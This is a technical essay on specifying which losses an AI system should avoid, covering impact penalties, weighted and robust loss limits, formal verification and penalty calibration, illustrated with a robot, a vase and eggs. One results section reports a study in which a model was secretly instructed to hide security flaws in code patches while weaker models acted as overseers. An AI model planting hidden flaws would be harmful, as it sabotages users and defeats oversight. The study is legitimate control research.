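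The second premise is also true, but the weights can be very inaccurate without changing what the robot does. In the earlier kitchen example, breaking the heirloom vase had an expected loss of 45, and the shortcut through it saved time worth 0.2. Any estimate above 0.2 would have protected the vase, so the designer could have set it 200 times too low. Each egg had an expected loss of 0.09, and the robot would have made the five-egg omelette, worth 10, at any estimate below 2 per egg. The margin for error shrinks as the reward gets closer to the loss. If the shortcut saved time worth 40, the robot would break the vase if the designer estimated the loss at 39 instead of 45.

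Someone can place the heirloom above 0.2 and an egg below 2 even if they are far from being able to write down everything people want, so the third premise is doubtful.

### Why weights take less than a goal

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong rejects the third premise. He says it is "strictly easier" to choose preferences for a low-impact system than to define a utility function that would be safe to maximise. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about what a low-impact system should do. He thinks people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would accept the advice to leave vases alone and ignore air currents.

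Part of this claim is a matter of logic. Anyone with a complete utility function could calculate how bad each loss would be, but they couldn't work backwards from those weights to the utility function, because many utility functions give the same weights. For example, one owner may want the living room turned into a library and another may want a gym, but if both want the vase to stay whole, the same penalty for breaking it would suit both. A room with twenty things in it needs twenty weights, whereas an objective for improving the room also has to rank everything the robot could buy, build or rearrange.

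The third premise is therefore false as stated. The robot still needs a goal, but it can be a narrow one, such as making an omelette. But this doesn't make the weights easy to find. Armstrong offers no survey to support his claim about agreement, and his example only separates things that matter from things that don't, without helping to grade the things that do.

Krakovna's "minimalistic value alignment" would also need less human input than a full account of what people want. On AXRP, she pointed out that many feared catastrophes are side effects. The standard example is a system told to make paperclips that converts the Earth into them. To prevent this, a designer has to know that people want to keep the Earth, but not how they want the paperclip business to develop.

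The more readable reward function that she hoped for could also expose mistakes. An owner reading a list that gives the heirloom a weight of 45, the fire extinguisher 10 and an egg 0.5 might notice that the family photographs are missing. The same omission would be much harder to find in a neural network that scores the household as a whole. This advantage depends on the weights being attached to things people recognise. Weights on a network's internal features would be about as hard to read as any other learned reward.

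### What a partial account can get wrong

Armstrong still expects choosing these preferences to be the hardest part of the design. The two opinions are consistent, since choosing the preferences can be easier than solving ethics but harder than finding the right formula.

The list of weights may also be short only because it relies on concepts that someone else has to define. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) describes a formal specification as a program that checks whether another program complies, and reports a conjecture that many tasks would need specifications of more than a million lines. The European Union's AI Act has 144 pages and is still far from formal. The entry "the vase is whole: 45" is short, but the model must already contain a definition of a whole vase.

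#### Ambiguous evidence

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no amount of behavioural data can establish what people ought to value. The same recorded choice may come from a deep commitment, a whim, conformity to others, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence what the AI system does later.

Ambiguity about a person's reasons causes fewer problems when a designer is choosing a weight than when they are specifying a goal. Someone might walk around a vase because they love it or because they dislike noise. A robot shouldn't knock it over in either case, so the designer can give that loss a substantial weight without knowing the reason. The reason matters if the robot could quietly give the vase away, because only someone who loves it would mind.

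#### Values with no common measure

Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights. A designer can keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. But the system eventually has to choose among the remaining options, and Spizzirri argues that doing so requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time.

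A rule about losses also allows a system to leave things as they are. A robot that can't compare one family's heirloom with another's can refuse any job that would destroy either. This makes the robot somewhat less useful, but it doesn't have to rank the two. Refusing stops working when inaction is also terrible. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, describes a medical system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. If the system does nothing, all six go untreated.

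#### Losses that people notice too late

People may not know in advance what they would miss. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* suggests that they may not even know which specification they would prefer. Suppose a family lets a robot replace the kitchen with a machine that delivers finished meals. Months later, they realise that cooking together was when they used to talk. They would have listed an heirloom as something to protect, but probably not the kitchen. A neutral measure has an advantage here because it can count the lost kitchen before anyone notices that it mattered.

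An AI system can also change what a protected good consists of. In Spizzirri's example, designers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before any consequential action. The assistant later becomes good at building emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. They can still say no, so a measure that gives weight to the option to refuse would show no loss.

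Spizzirri attributes the problem to specifications that have stopped changing, but accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring. However, revision works much better for some mistakes than for others. If the weight on the vase is too high, the robot refuses a reasonable job, the owner complains, and someone lowers the weight. If the weight is too low, the owner may find out only after the robot has broken the vase.

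### Errors in weights and errors in objectives

Any list of weights will contain mistakes, so the regress argument also depends on how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose breaking the heirloom vase would be a loss of 45, but the designer sets it at 30 and gets everything else right. The robot breaks the vase only for a gain of more than 30, so the net harm is less than 15. If the designer sets the loss at 60 instead, the robot may turn down a job worth up to 60, losing a net gain of at most 15. For a single choice, the harm from a wrong weight is never larger than the error in the weight.

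A robot can multiply an error in its objective by pursuing it. Suppose the designer, thinking of the heirloom, gives the robot 45 points for every vase in the house, but a shop-bought vase is worth only 1 to the owner. The robot then has a reason to fill the house with shop-bought vases, and each one adds 44 to the total error. A penalty that ignores gains creates no such incentive, because the robot can do no better than reduce it to zero. If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, then doing nothing keeps it at zero whatever the weights are.

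| Mistake about vases | In a penalty on losses | In an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Value too low | robot breaks one for too small a gain | the same, and it makes too little effort to rescue one |
| Value too high | robot refuses some worthwhile jobs | the same, and it may guard or accumulate vases |
| Value missing | robot breaks one for any gain | robot breaks one for any gain |

The bottom row is the main case where the two approaches don't differ. Neither protects an item that nobody listed, and the error is the item's whole value. The harm still can't exceed the error, but that limit helps little if the missing item is breathable air.

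The difference also disappears if the designer rewards gains. Alamdari and colleagues' basic formula rewards a robot for improving other people's prospects, and Heitzig and Potham make human power the robot's whole objective. A mistaken weight in either system can motivate the robot to act, just as a mistake in any other objective can.

#### Searching for the gaps

Even rare gaps become dangerous when a system has many plans to choose from. Suppose every plan for a task destroys a different valuable object, and each object has an independent 1% chance of being missing from the list. Correct weights would rule out all the plans. If a robot can think of only one plan, there is a 1% chance that the plan is permitted. With 100 plans, the chance that at least one is permitted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 1,000 plans it is over 99.99%. The list is equally accurate in each case, but a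 more capable planner is more likely to find a plan that destroys something missing from it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a highly capable system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, and give a lower bound on how much information about the designer's true preferences the score must contain to avoid catastrophe. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which the system could bring about any particular outcome.

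The second factor arises because a safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs to specify about a million. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future course of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

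The size of this bound depends on the assumption that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Under that assumption, a system could learn that people hate losing one vase and still not know whether they would mind losing a second. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They expect the grouping to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

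A penalty on lost options falls outside the theorem for another reason. The theorem covers objectives that the designer fixes without any information about the actual environment. The penalty compares an outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and what would have happened depends on that environment. The astronomical figures therefore don't automatically apply, though this doesn't protect the items missing from the list.

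However, they also prove that if a system must stay close to the behaviour of an untrained one, even a tiny amount of information about preferences can be enough for it to do better than the untrained system. The proof needs only a mild condition, and the improvement may be small. An impact penalty is a similar restraint, although it limits lost options instead of changes in behaviour. In both cases, the designer relies on a safe default for whatever the information about values leaves out.

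### Whether harm can be specified completely

Young goes further than saying that harm is hard to specify, and argues that nobody can ever specify it completely. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and S the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the classification is to begin with, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

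I(O; S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch assumes that true harm, because it is external to the specification, contains information that the specification lacks. This contradicts the idea of a perfect specification, which would lack nothing. But a specification can fully describe something external to it. If the only harm in some small world were the demolition of any of fifty listed buildings, a specification could contain the whole list. Young may be right that real harm is different, because it depends on context and people mean different things by it, but the theorem assumes this difference and doesn't prove it.

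Even if the theorem is true, a safety rule doesn't have to be complete. Young proposes measuring safety by the ratio I(O; S)/H(O), where a lower ratio means a more dangerous system.

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 0.41 |
| Precise | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.83 |

The cautious rule prevents all the harm but gets half the score of the rule that allows one harmful action, because it doesn't specify which of the forbidden actions were harmless. That omission matters for usefulness but not for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of specification conservative. Young acknowledges that the framework treats harm as all or nothing, so it also can't distinguish a rule that allows breaking an egg from one that allows breaking an heirloom.

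### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about what matters. There are N participants and M objectives, each of which gives every state of some task a score between 0 and 1. The participants exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with a probability of more than 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

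M × N² × log(1/ε)

however much computing power they have.

Nayebi proves this with a hard case in which each participant has a private number, drawn at random from a large range, and the objective is the scaled sum of all the numbers. No participant can estimate the sum accurately until the others have described their numbers in enough detail. For two participants, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this takes at least log₂(0.9/0.02), or about 5.5 bits. Each objective has separate inputs, so agreeing on one doesn't help the participants agree on another.

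At a minimum of 5.5 bits per objective, 20 objectives need at least 110 bits, and a million need at least 5.5 million, which is less than a megabyte. The number of objectives is therefore a barrier only when it is astronomically large, as it would be with one objective for every state. A room with 100 breakable items has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but a designer who weights the items needs only 100 weights. Real values are also less independent than the hard case assumes. For example, someone who treasures a grandmother's vase probably treasures her letters too.

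Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, concludes that people should agree on a small set of values rather than try to encode all of them. But a short list removes only one source of difficulty. Under further assumptions about how the participants communicate, the bound on the communication they need also grows with the number of states in each task. Participants who learn by sampling may need on the order of a million samples to find a disagreement about one situation in a million. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety, but someone first has to identify them.

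These bounds are about reaching agreement, but people and an AI system can agree and both be wrong. For example, the family and the robot might have agreed completely, but wrongly, that nobody would miss the kitchen.

#### A small set that includes low impact

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes such a set, with five parts in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact part is a version of attainable utility preservation for a system that is uncertain about the state of the world.

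Nayebi proves that small errors in this design have limited effects. The system fails in a given step if it lies, fails to wait for approval or incurs an impact penalty. The probability of failure is at most C × ε, where ε combines errors in the learned objective and in planning. C is the sum of 1/Δ over three safety margins Δ, which depend on the gaps between the weights of the five parts. If each margin is 10 and ε is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%, and doubling ε raises that limit to 6%. A designer can't make the system safer just by multiplying all the weights by ten, because that also multiplies the effect of any mistake in measuring the five parts.

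This partly answers the regress argument, since the designer can give useful guarantees without specifying everything people value. However, the impact penalty protects only what its auxiliary goals measure, and the proofs don't assume any particular choice of goals. If none of the chosen goals depends on the heirloom, the system can break it without failing in Nayebi's sense.

The strict order of priority also means that no task reward can make up for a penalised loss, so if broken eggs count at all, the system can't justify making an omelette. Nayebi mentions a version that ignores impacts below some tolerance. To permit breaking eggs but protect the heirloom, the measure would still have to score the two losses differently, which again requires some information about what people care about.

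### Who decides which losses matter

Young proposes measuring how much people disagree about a concept such as harm by the entropy of the meanings they give it. The entropy is 0.08 bits if 99 people out of 100 count a loss as harmful and one doesn't, and 1 bit if they are evenly split. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. That seems plausible for broken bones and burned houses, but even physical harms become controversial when a system has to trade them off against each other. People agree that injuries to passengers and pedestrians are both bad, but they disagree about which a self-driving car should prioritize avoiding.

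People can also disagree about whether a loss is bad at all. Suppose an AI system could permanently delete an archive of old medical records. Researchers might consider this a serious loss, while patients who never agreed to the archive might be relieved. Compromising on how much weight to give the loss wouldn't settle the disagreement, because these patients would want the archive deleted.

Voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a new power line will destroy a town's old tree, its playground or its village hall. Three residents rank these losses from worst to least bad:

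- Resident A: tree, playground, hall.
- Resident B: playground, hall, tree.
- Resident C: hall, tree, playground.

Two of the three think losing the tree is worse than losing the playground, two think losing the playground is worse than losing the hall, and two think losing the hall is worse than losing the tree. Whichever one the town gives up, a majority would have preferred to give up one of the others.

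*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of limits on AI, includes the general version of this problem, Arrow's theorem. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person always gets their way. A town could avoid the theorem by averaging numerical weights, but it would then need a common scale for different people's losses, and nobody has agreed on one.

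Another rule would protect anything that someone objects to losing. This might work in a household of four. But if each of a town's 500 residents had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given loss, the chance that nobody objected would be about 0.7%, so the rule would prevent almost every such loss. It would still let a robot disturb the air currents, the case where Armstrong's claim about agreement is most convincing.

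The owner of a household robot could set most of its weights, but not those for other people's belongings, such as a guest's coat or a child's drawing. Nobody has comparable authority over everything a power grid affects. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* warns that choosing a specification may be premature, and even inappropriate, while we know so little about which specifications people would prefer. But a developer who builds the system anyway can't avoid choosing, since leaving a loss out of the state description gives it a weight of zero.

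## Stating a checkable limit when the weights are only partly known

A designer who cannot say exactly how much more a vase matters than an egg may still be able to give a range. A safety specification can then require a limit on losses to hold for every weighting in that range.

### What the verifier has to prove

Let dᵢ be the drop in the chance of achieving goal i, discounted for delay, compared with a fixed baseline. Gains count as 0, and dᵢ is 1 if a goal that was certain becomes impossible. With n goals and a limit L, the neutral limit is

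(1/n) × Σ over goals i of dᵢ ≤ L

The weighted limit gives each goal its own weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

Σ over goals i of wᵢ × dᵢ ≤ L

If the designer knows only that the right weights are somewhere in a set W, the system can instead have to meet a robust limit:

Σ over goals i of wᵢ × dᵢ ≤ L, for every weighting w in W

This fits the design of guaranteed-safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use a set of specifications. Each weighting in W gives one specification, and the system must satisfy them all. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system is under no pressure to keep optimising. A limit has this property, since a loss just under L satisfies it as fully as a loss of zero.

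If the world model includes chance, a limit on the average loss is too weak. A gamble with a 50% chance of destroying a vase of weight 0.9 has an average loss of 0.45, which passes a limit of 0.5. A stricter rule would require that the probability of the loss exceeding L be at most, say, one in a thousand. Engineers can write such requirements in probabilistic versions of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis in the work it covered.

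In a small model, the verifier could calculate how attainable each goal is from each state and mark every state where the loss exceeds L for some weighting in W. It could then calculate the probability that the robot's policy ever leads to a marked state. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives efficient algorithms for handling several probability requirements at once. For example, a designer could check whether any policy finishes the omelette with a probability of at least 0.95 and avoids the marked states with a probability of at least 0.999. The designer could also plot the trade-off between the two probabilities to see how much a stricter safety requirement reduces the chance of finishing the omelette.

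### An egg, a vase and a limit of 0.5

Suppose the only goals are to keep an egg and a vase intact, and nobody can mend or replace either. If the egg has weight w, breaking it is a loss of w and breaking the vase is a loss of 1 − w. The limit on loss is 0.5.

| Egg's weight | Loss from breaking the egg | Loss from breaking the vase | Robot may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 (neutral) | 0.5 | 0.5 | either, but not both |
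| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.9 | the egg only |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | neither |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | neither |

The neutral limit lets the robot break either the egg or the vase, and lowering it even slightly would protect both. Suppose the designer knows only that the egg's weight is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the vase could matter anywhere from one and a half to nine times as much as the egg. For every weighting in that range, breaking the egg stays within the limit and breaking the vase exceeds it.

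If the egg's weight might be as high as 0.6, the robot must not break the egg, even though the true weight could be 0.1. Adding weightings to W never makes the limit forbid fewer actions and can make it forbid more, which makes the robot safer but less useful.

If W contains every possible weighting, the worst one puts all its weight on the goal whose attainability drops most. The robust limit then requires that no goal become less attainable by more than L. This rules out every complete loss, however trivial, but still allows losses that are easy to remedy. In the earlier example of a trip to the shop, breaking an egg makes the goal of serving an omelette only 0.18 less attainable if any egg will do.

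If doing nothing is the baseline, a robot that does nothing could meet any of these limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its design for AI agents, where a safety layer could be certified by blocking every action. A designer who chooses a wide W should therefore also check that the robot can still do its job.

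The limit has the opposite fault for small losses, because it lets the robot break the egg for no reason. The robot can avoid this waste by planning with a penalty on losses, while the verifier checks only the limit.

### How little the owner has to say

Decision analysts have worked with partly known weights for decades. Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming* reviews methods that turn a person's statements into constraints on the weights, then look for conclusions that hold for every weighting that meets those constraints. These conclusions still hold if further information only narrows the set. A designer can therefore start with a wide W and question the owner only where the verdict is still undecided. If the egg's weight is between 0.1 and 0.6, the designer only needs to find out whether it is above 0.5 to settle the verdict on the egg.

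The loss is a weighted sum, so if linear constraints define W, the largest loss occurs at one of W's corners. The verifier can therefore check only the corners instead of every weighting. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) describes the same shortcut for comparing options.

The owner may need to provide only a ranking. Suppose the owner says that an heirloom matters at least as much as a mug, and the mug at least as much as an egg. The set of weightings that fit this ranking has three corners.

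| Weights (heirloom, mug, egg) | Break egg | Break mug | Break egg and mug | Break heirloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Worst case** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |

Although the owner hasn't given any numerical weights, with a limit of 0.5 the robot may break the egg or the mug, but not both, and it must not break the heirloom.

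Contradictory statements are more dangerous than vague ones. If the owner says that the heirloom matters twice as much as the mug, the mug as much as the egg and the egg as much as the heirloom, no weighting fits, and W is empty. Any claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so the verifier would certify the robot no matter what it destroyed. The verifier must therefore also prove that W contains at least one weighting. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend showing people what their earlier answers imply before they answer the next question, which would prevent most such contradictions.

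W can also represent disagreement between people. If a plan passes under each resident's own weights, it passes under every average of them, so a town doesn't have to settle whose weights count for more. Each resident's veto is limited, because each resident's weights must add up to 1 and so can exceed 0.5 on at most one item. But this rule treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which is itself a value judgement.

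If every plan fails, the designer might settle for the one with the smallest worst-case regret, as in the earlier method for choosing questions. Salo and Hämäläinen show that this choice can depend on irrelevant alternatives. In their example, one option has a worst-case regret of 0.2 and another 0.3. Adding a third option with a higher worst-case regret than either raises the first figure to 0.4 and leaves the second at 0.3, which reverses the recommendation. A fixed limit avoids this because whether a plan passes doesn't depend on which others are available.

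### Where values enter a neutral specification

A designer who chooses the neutral limit to avoid judgements of value still has to make at least four of them:

- **State description.** The verifier can detect only the differences that the model records. When the measure counts states, recording nine positions for an egg can also make the egg outweigh a vase.
- **Goal set.** A goal that nobody listed has a weight of zero in every weighting, so widening W does nothing to protect it. Listing more goals about vases than about eggs also favours vases.
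- **Baseline.** This determines which losses count as the system's doing. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is disastrous for a system driving a car on a motorway. If the baseline is a crash, a policy that also crashes causes no measured loss. Experts could write a safe default policy instead, but they would then be deciding what is safe.
- **Limit.** With two equally weighted goals, a limit of 0.5 permits one complete loss, and with twenty it permits ten. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation.

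The choice of baseline also affects whether small losses add up. Suppose a room contains ten items, each with a weight of 0.1. If the verifier compares each action with doing nothing at that step, each breakage counts as a loss of 0.1, and the robot can break all ten items without exceeding a limit of 0.5. If the verifier instead compares the final state with the starting state, the robot has to stop after breaking five.

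### When a network decides what "intact" means

Proving that the vase stays intact requires a formal definition of "intact". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes this difficulty for a network that classifies pictures of animals. Formal methods require an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer, and someone who had that definition could probably classify the pictures without the network.

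Xie, Kersting and Neider deal with this by putting a second network inside the specification, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a stop sign, so they train a separate network to recognise stop signs. They can then try to prove that whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network issues a command to slow down. Such a specification is level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. For the vase, a network could label camera images "intact" or "broken", and the verifier could bound the probability that the robot's actions lead to the label "broken".

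Such a proof is about the label. It would still be valid if the network called a glued vase intact, or if the robot left the vase with its crack facing the wall. To draw a conclusion about the vase itself, we also need the network's miss rate μ, the share of broken vases that it labels intact. If the robot breaks the vase with probability p, the label "broken" appears with probability at least (1 − μ) × p. A proof that the label appears with probability at most 0.001 therefore implies

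p ≤ 0.001/(1 − μ)

With a miss rate of 1%, the bound on p is about 0.001. With a miss rate of 90% it is 0.01, and if the network misses every broken vase, the proof gives no bound on p. The miss rate also has to hold for the broken vases this robot would leave behind. A robot that searches for plans with a low measured loss may favour plans where the network is wrong, so a miss rate measured on ordinary test photographs could be much too low.

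Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data from the first, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. For household robots, a regulator would then be deciding questions such as whether a chipped vase still counts as whole.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tries to prove only that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is correct about the world. Each certificate lists the human or machine judgements it relies on, so a user who distrusts one of them can reject the certificate.

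One of Koomullil's experiments shows how much can depend on the specification. A formal checker examined an agent's proposed actions on a computer's files. It blocked 67% of the unsafe test actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and didn't block any harmless deletions. It fell short of its 95% target because its definitions of unsafe actions were incomplete. The log of missed attacks showed which clauses needed extending, which is an advantage over a network that fails without explanation, but this helps less if a missed action has already destroyed something irreplaceable.

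Sometimes the designer can avoid defining the difficult concept. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalise safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot formalise correct object recognition. Similarly, a rule that keeps the robot's arm 20 centimetres from the cabinet could protect the vase without defining "intact". The robot then couldn't dust the cabinet, however.

### Calibrating a penalty to a target rate

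Another approach is to adjust the strength of a penalty as the system runs, until harmful actions are as rare as the designer wants. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a variant of attainable utility preservation. In place of auxiliary goals, they use any set of scores qᵢ, which could come from smaller AI models acting as overseers. The penalty for action a in state s is

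Δ(s, a) = Σ over scores i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is a cautious default action. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ × Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the strength of the penalty:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of loss and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore offsets 19 safe steps, which keeps the long-run rate of loss to about one in twenty.

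Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting strength and λ̄ is a strength at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 1, the bound for these settings is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, and it doesn't require an accurate model of the world.

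The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss, that the system observes each loss immediately, and that every other action incurs some penalty. Random errors and limited delays in observing losses weaken the bound only gradually. The assumption about penalties matters more for lost options. Suppose none of the scores depends on an heirloom, so breaking it incurs zero penalty, just like the default. Then no value of λ will stop the robot from breaking it for a small gain. Each such loss would raise λ, and the robot would give up more and more harmless actions instead.

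#### Results

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch without knowing what kind of flaw to expect. The least thorough patch never contained a planted flaw and served as the default.

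| Setting | Issues where the chosen patch had a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but safety considerably reduced the number of issues the system solved. At a target of 5%, the system solved only slightly more issues than it would have by always choosing the default.

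The effect on reward varied more in two text-based games in which players can deceive, steal or kill. In one, a target of 15% reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In the other, a target of 10% reduced it from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed penalty in a grid world where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. Both harmed animals on about the same share of steps, but the calibrated method earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed penalty earned 62. The fixed penalty made the agent wait too often in winter, when there were few animals to harm. This is good evidence that online calibration can help with the problem of choosing a penalty weight by trial and error, at least when the losses are small and frequent.

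#### What calibration leaves to the designer

Calibration sets how strong the penalty is, but people still choose what the penalty measures. In the games, Overman and Bayati had five overseers score harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In the grid world, they used one auxiliary goal for each of eight species. They also defined the loss, which in the games came from a list of 13 kinds of ethical violation.

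A limit on the average rate of loss protects irreplaceable things poorly. If breaking any object counts as a loss of 1, a target of 5% treats five broken heirlooms in 100 steps the same as five broken eggs. Even if the designer counted an egg as 0.01, breaking one heirloom in 100 steps would add only one percentage point to the average. The update rule also makes the robot less cautious after every step on which nothing breaks, so a broken heirloom may be the first sign that it has become too careless. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for them separately.

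### Whether a definition of catastrophe supplies a limit

The examples so far have used a limit of 0.5 without a reason for that number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale that could give such numbers a meaning. One end is the baseline value V₀, the value that people would get if nobody deployed the AI system. The other is the orthogonal value V⊥, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (here a number between 0 and 1, not a step size) if

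V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V₀

The paper illustrates V⊥ with the building game Minecraft. If someone filled a billion cells at random from 440 types of block, the result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. A drop from V₀ to V⊥ is therefore like losing the whole city the players have built. In a simpler grid world, the calculated values are about 7.8 for V₀ and 0 for V⊥, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase falls below V₀ by only a tiny fraction of the distance to V⊥.

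This makes a limit easier to interpret, since 0.5 now means undoing half of what makes the world better than an arbitrary one. Someone still has to choose η, and a verifier would need far more information than for the robust limit. To calculate V₀ and V⊥, the designer has to provide a probability distribution over their own possible reward functions and predict how the world would develop without the system. Marklund and colleagues intend the definition for theoretical analysis, and their measure of performance averages over the policies a design process might produce, whereas a verifier has to judge one particular policy.

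Averaging over reward functions can also hide a disaster. Suppose ten reward functions are equally likely, and each gives a baseline value of 10 and an orthogonal value of 0. A plan that scores 11 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth averages 9.9, so it counts as catastrophic only to degree 0.01. If the tenth function is correct, the plan loses all of the baseline's value. Applying a limit of 0.5 to each reward function separately, as the robust limit does with weightings, would rule the plan out.
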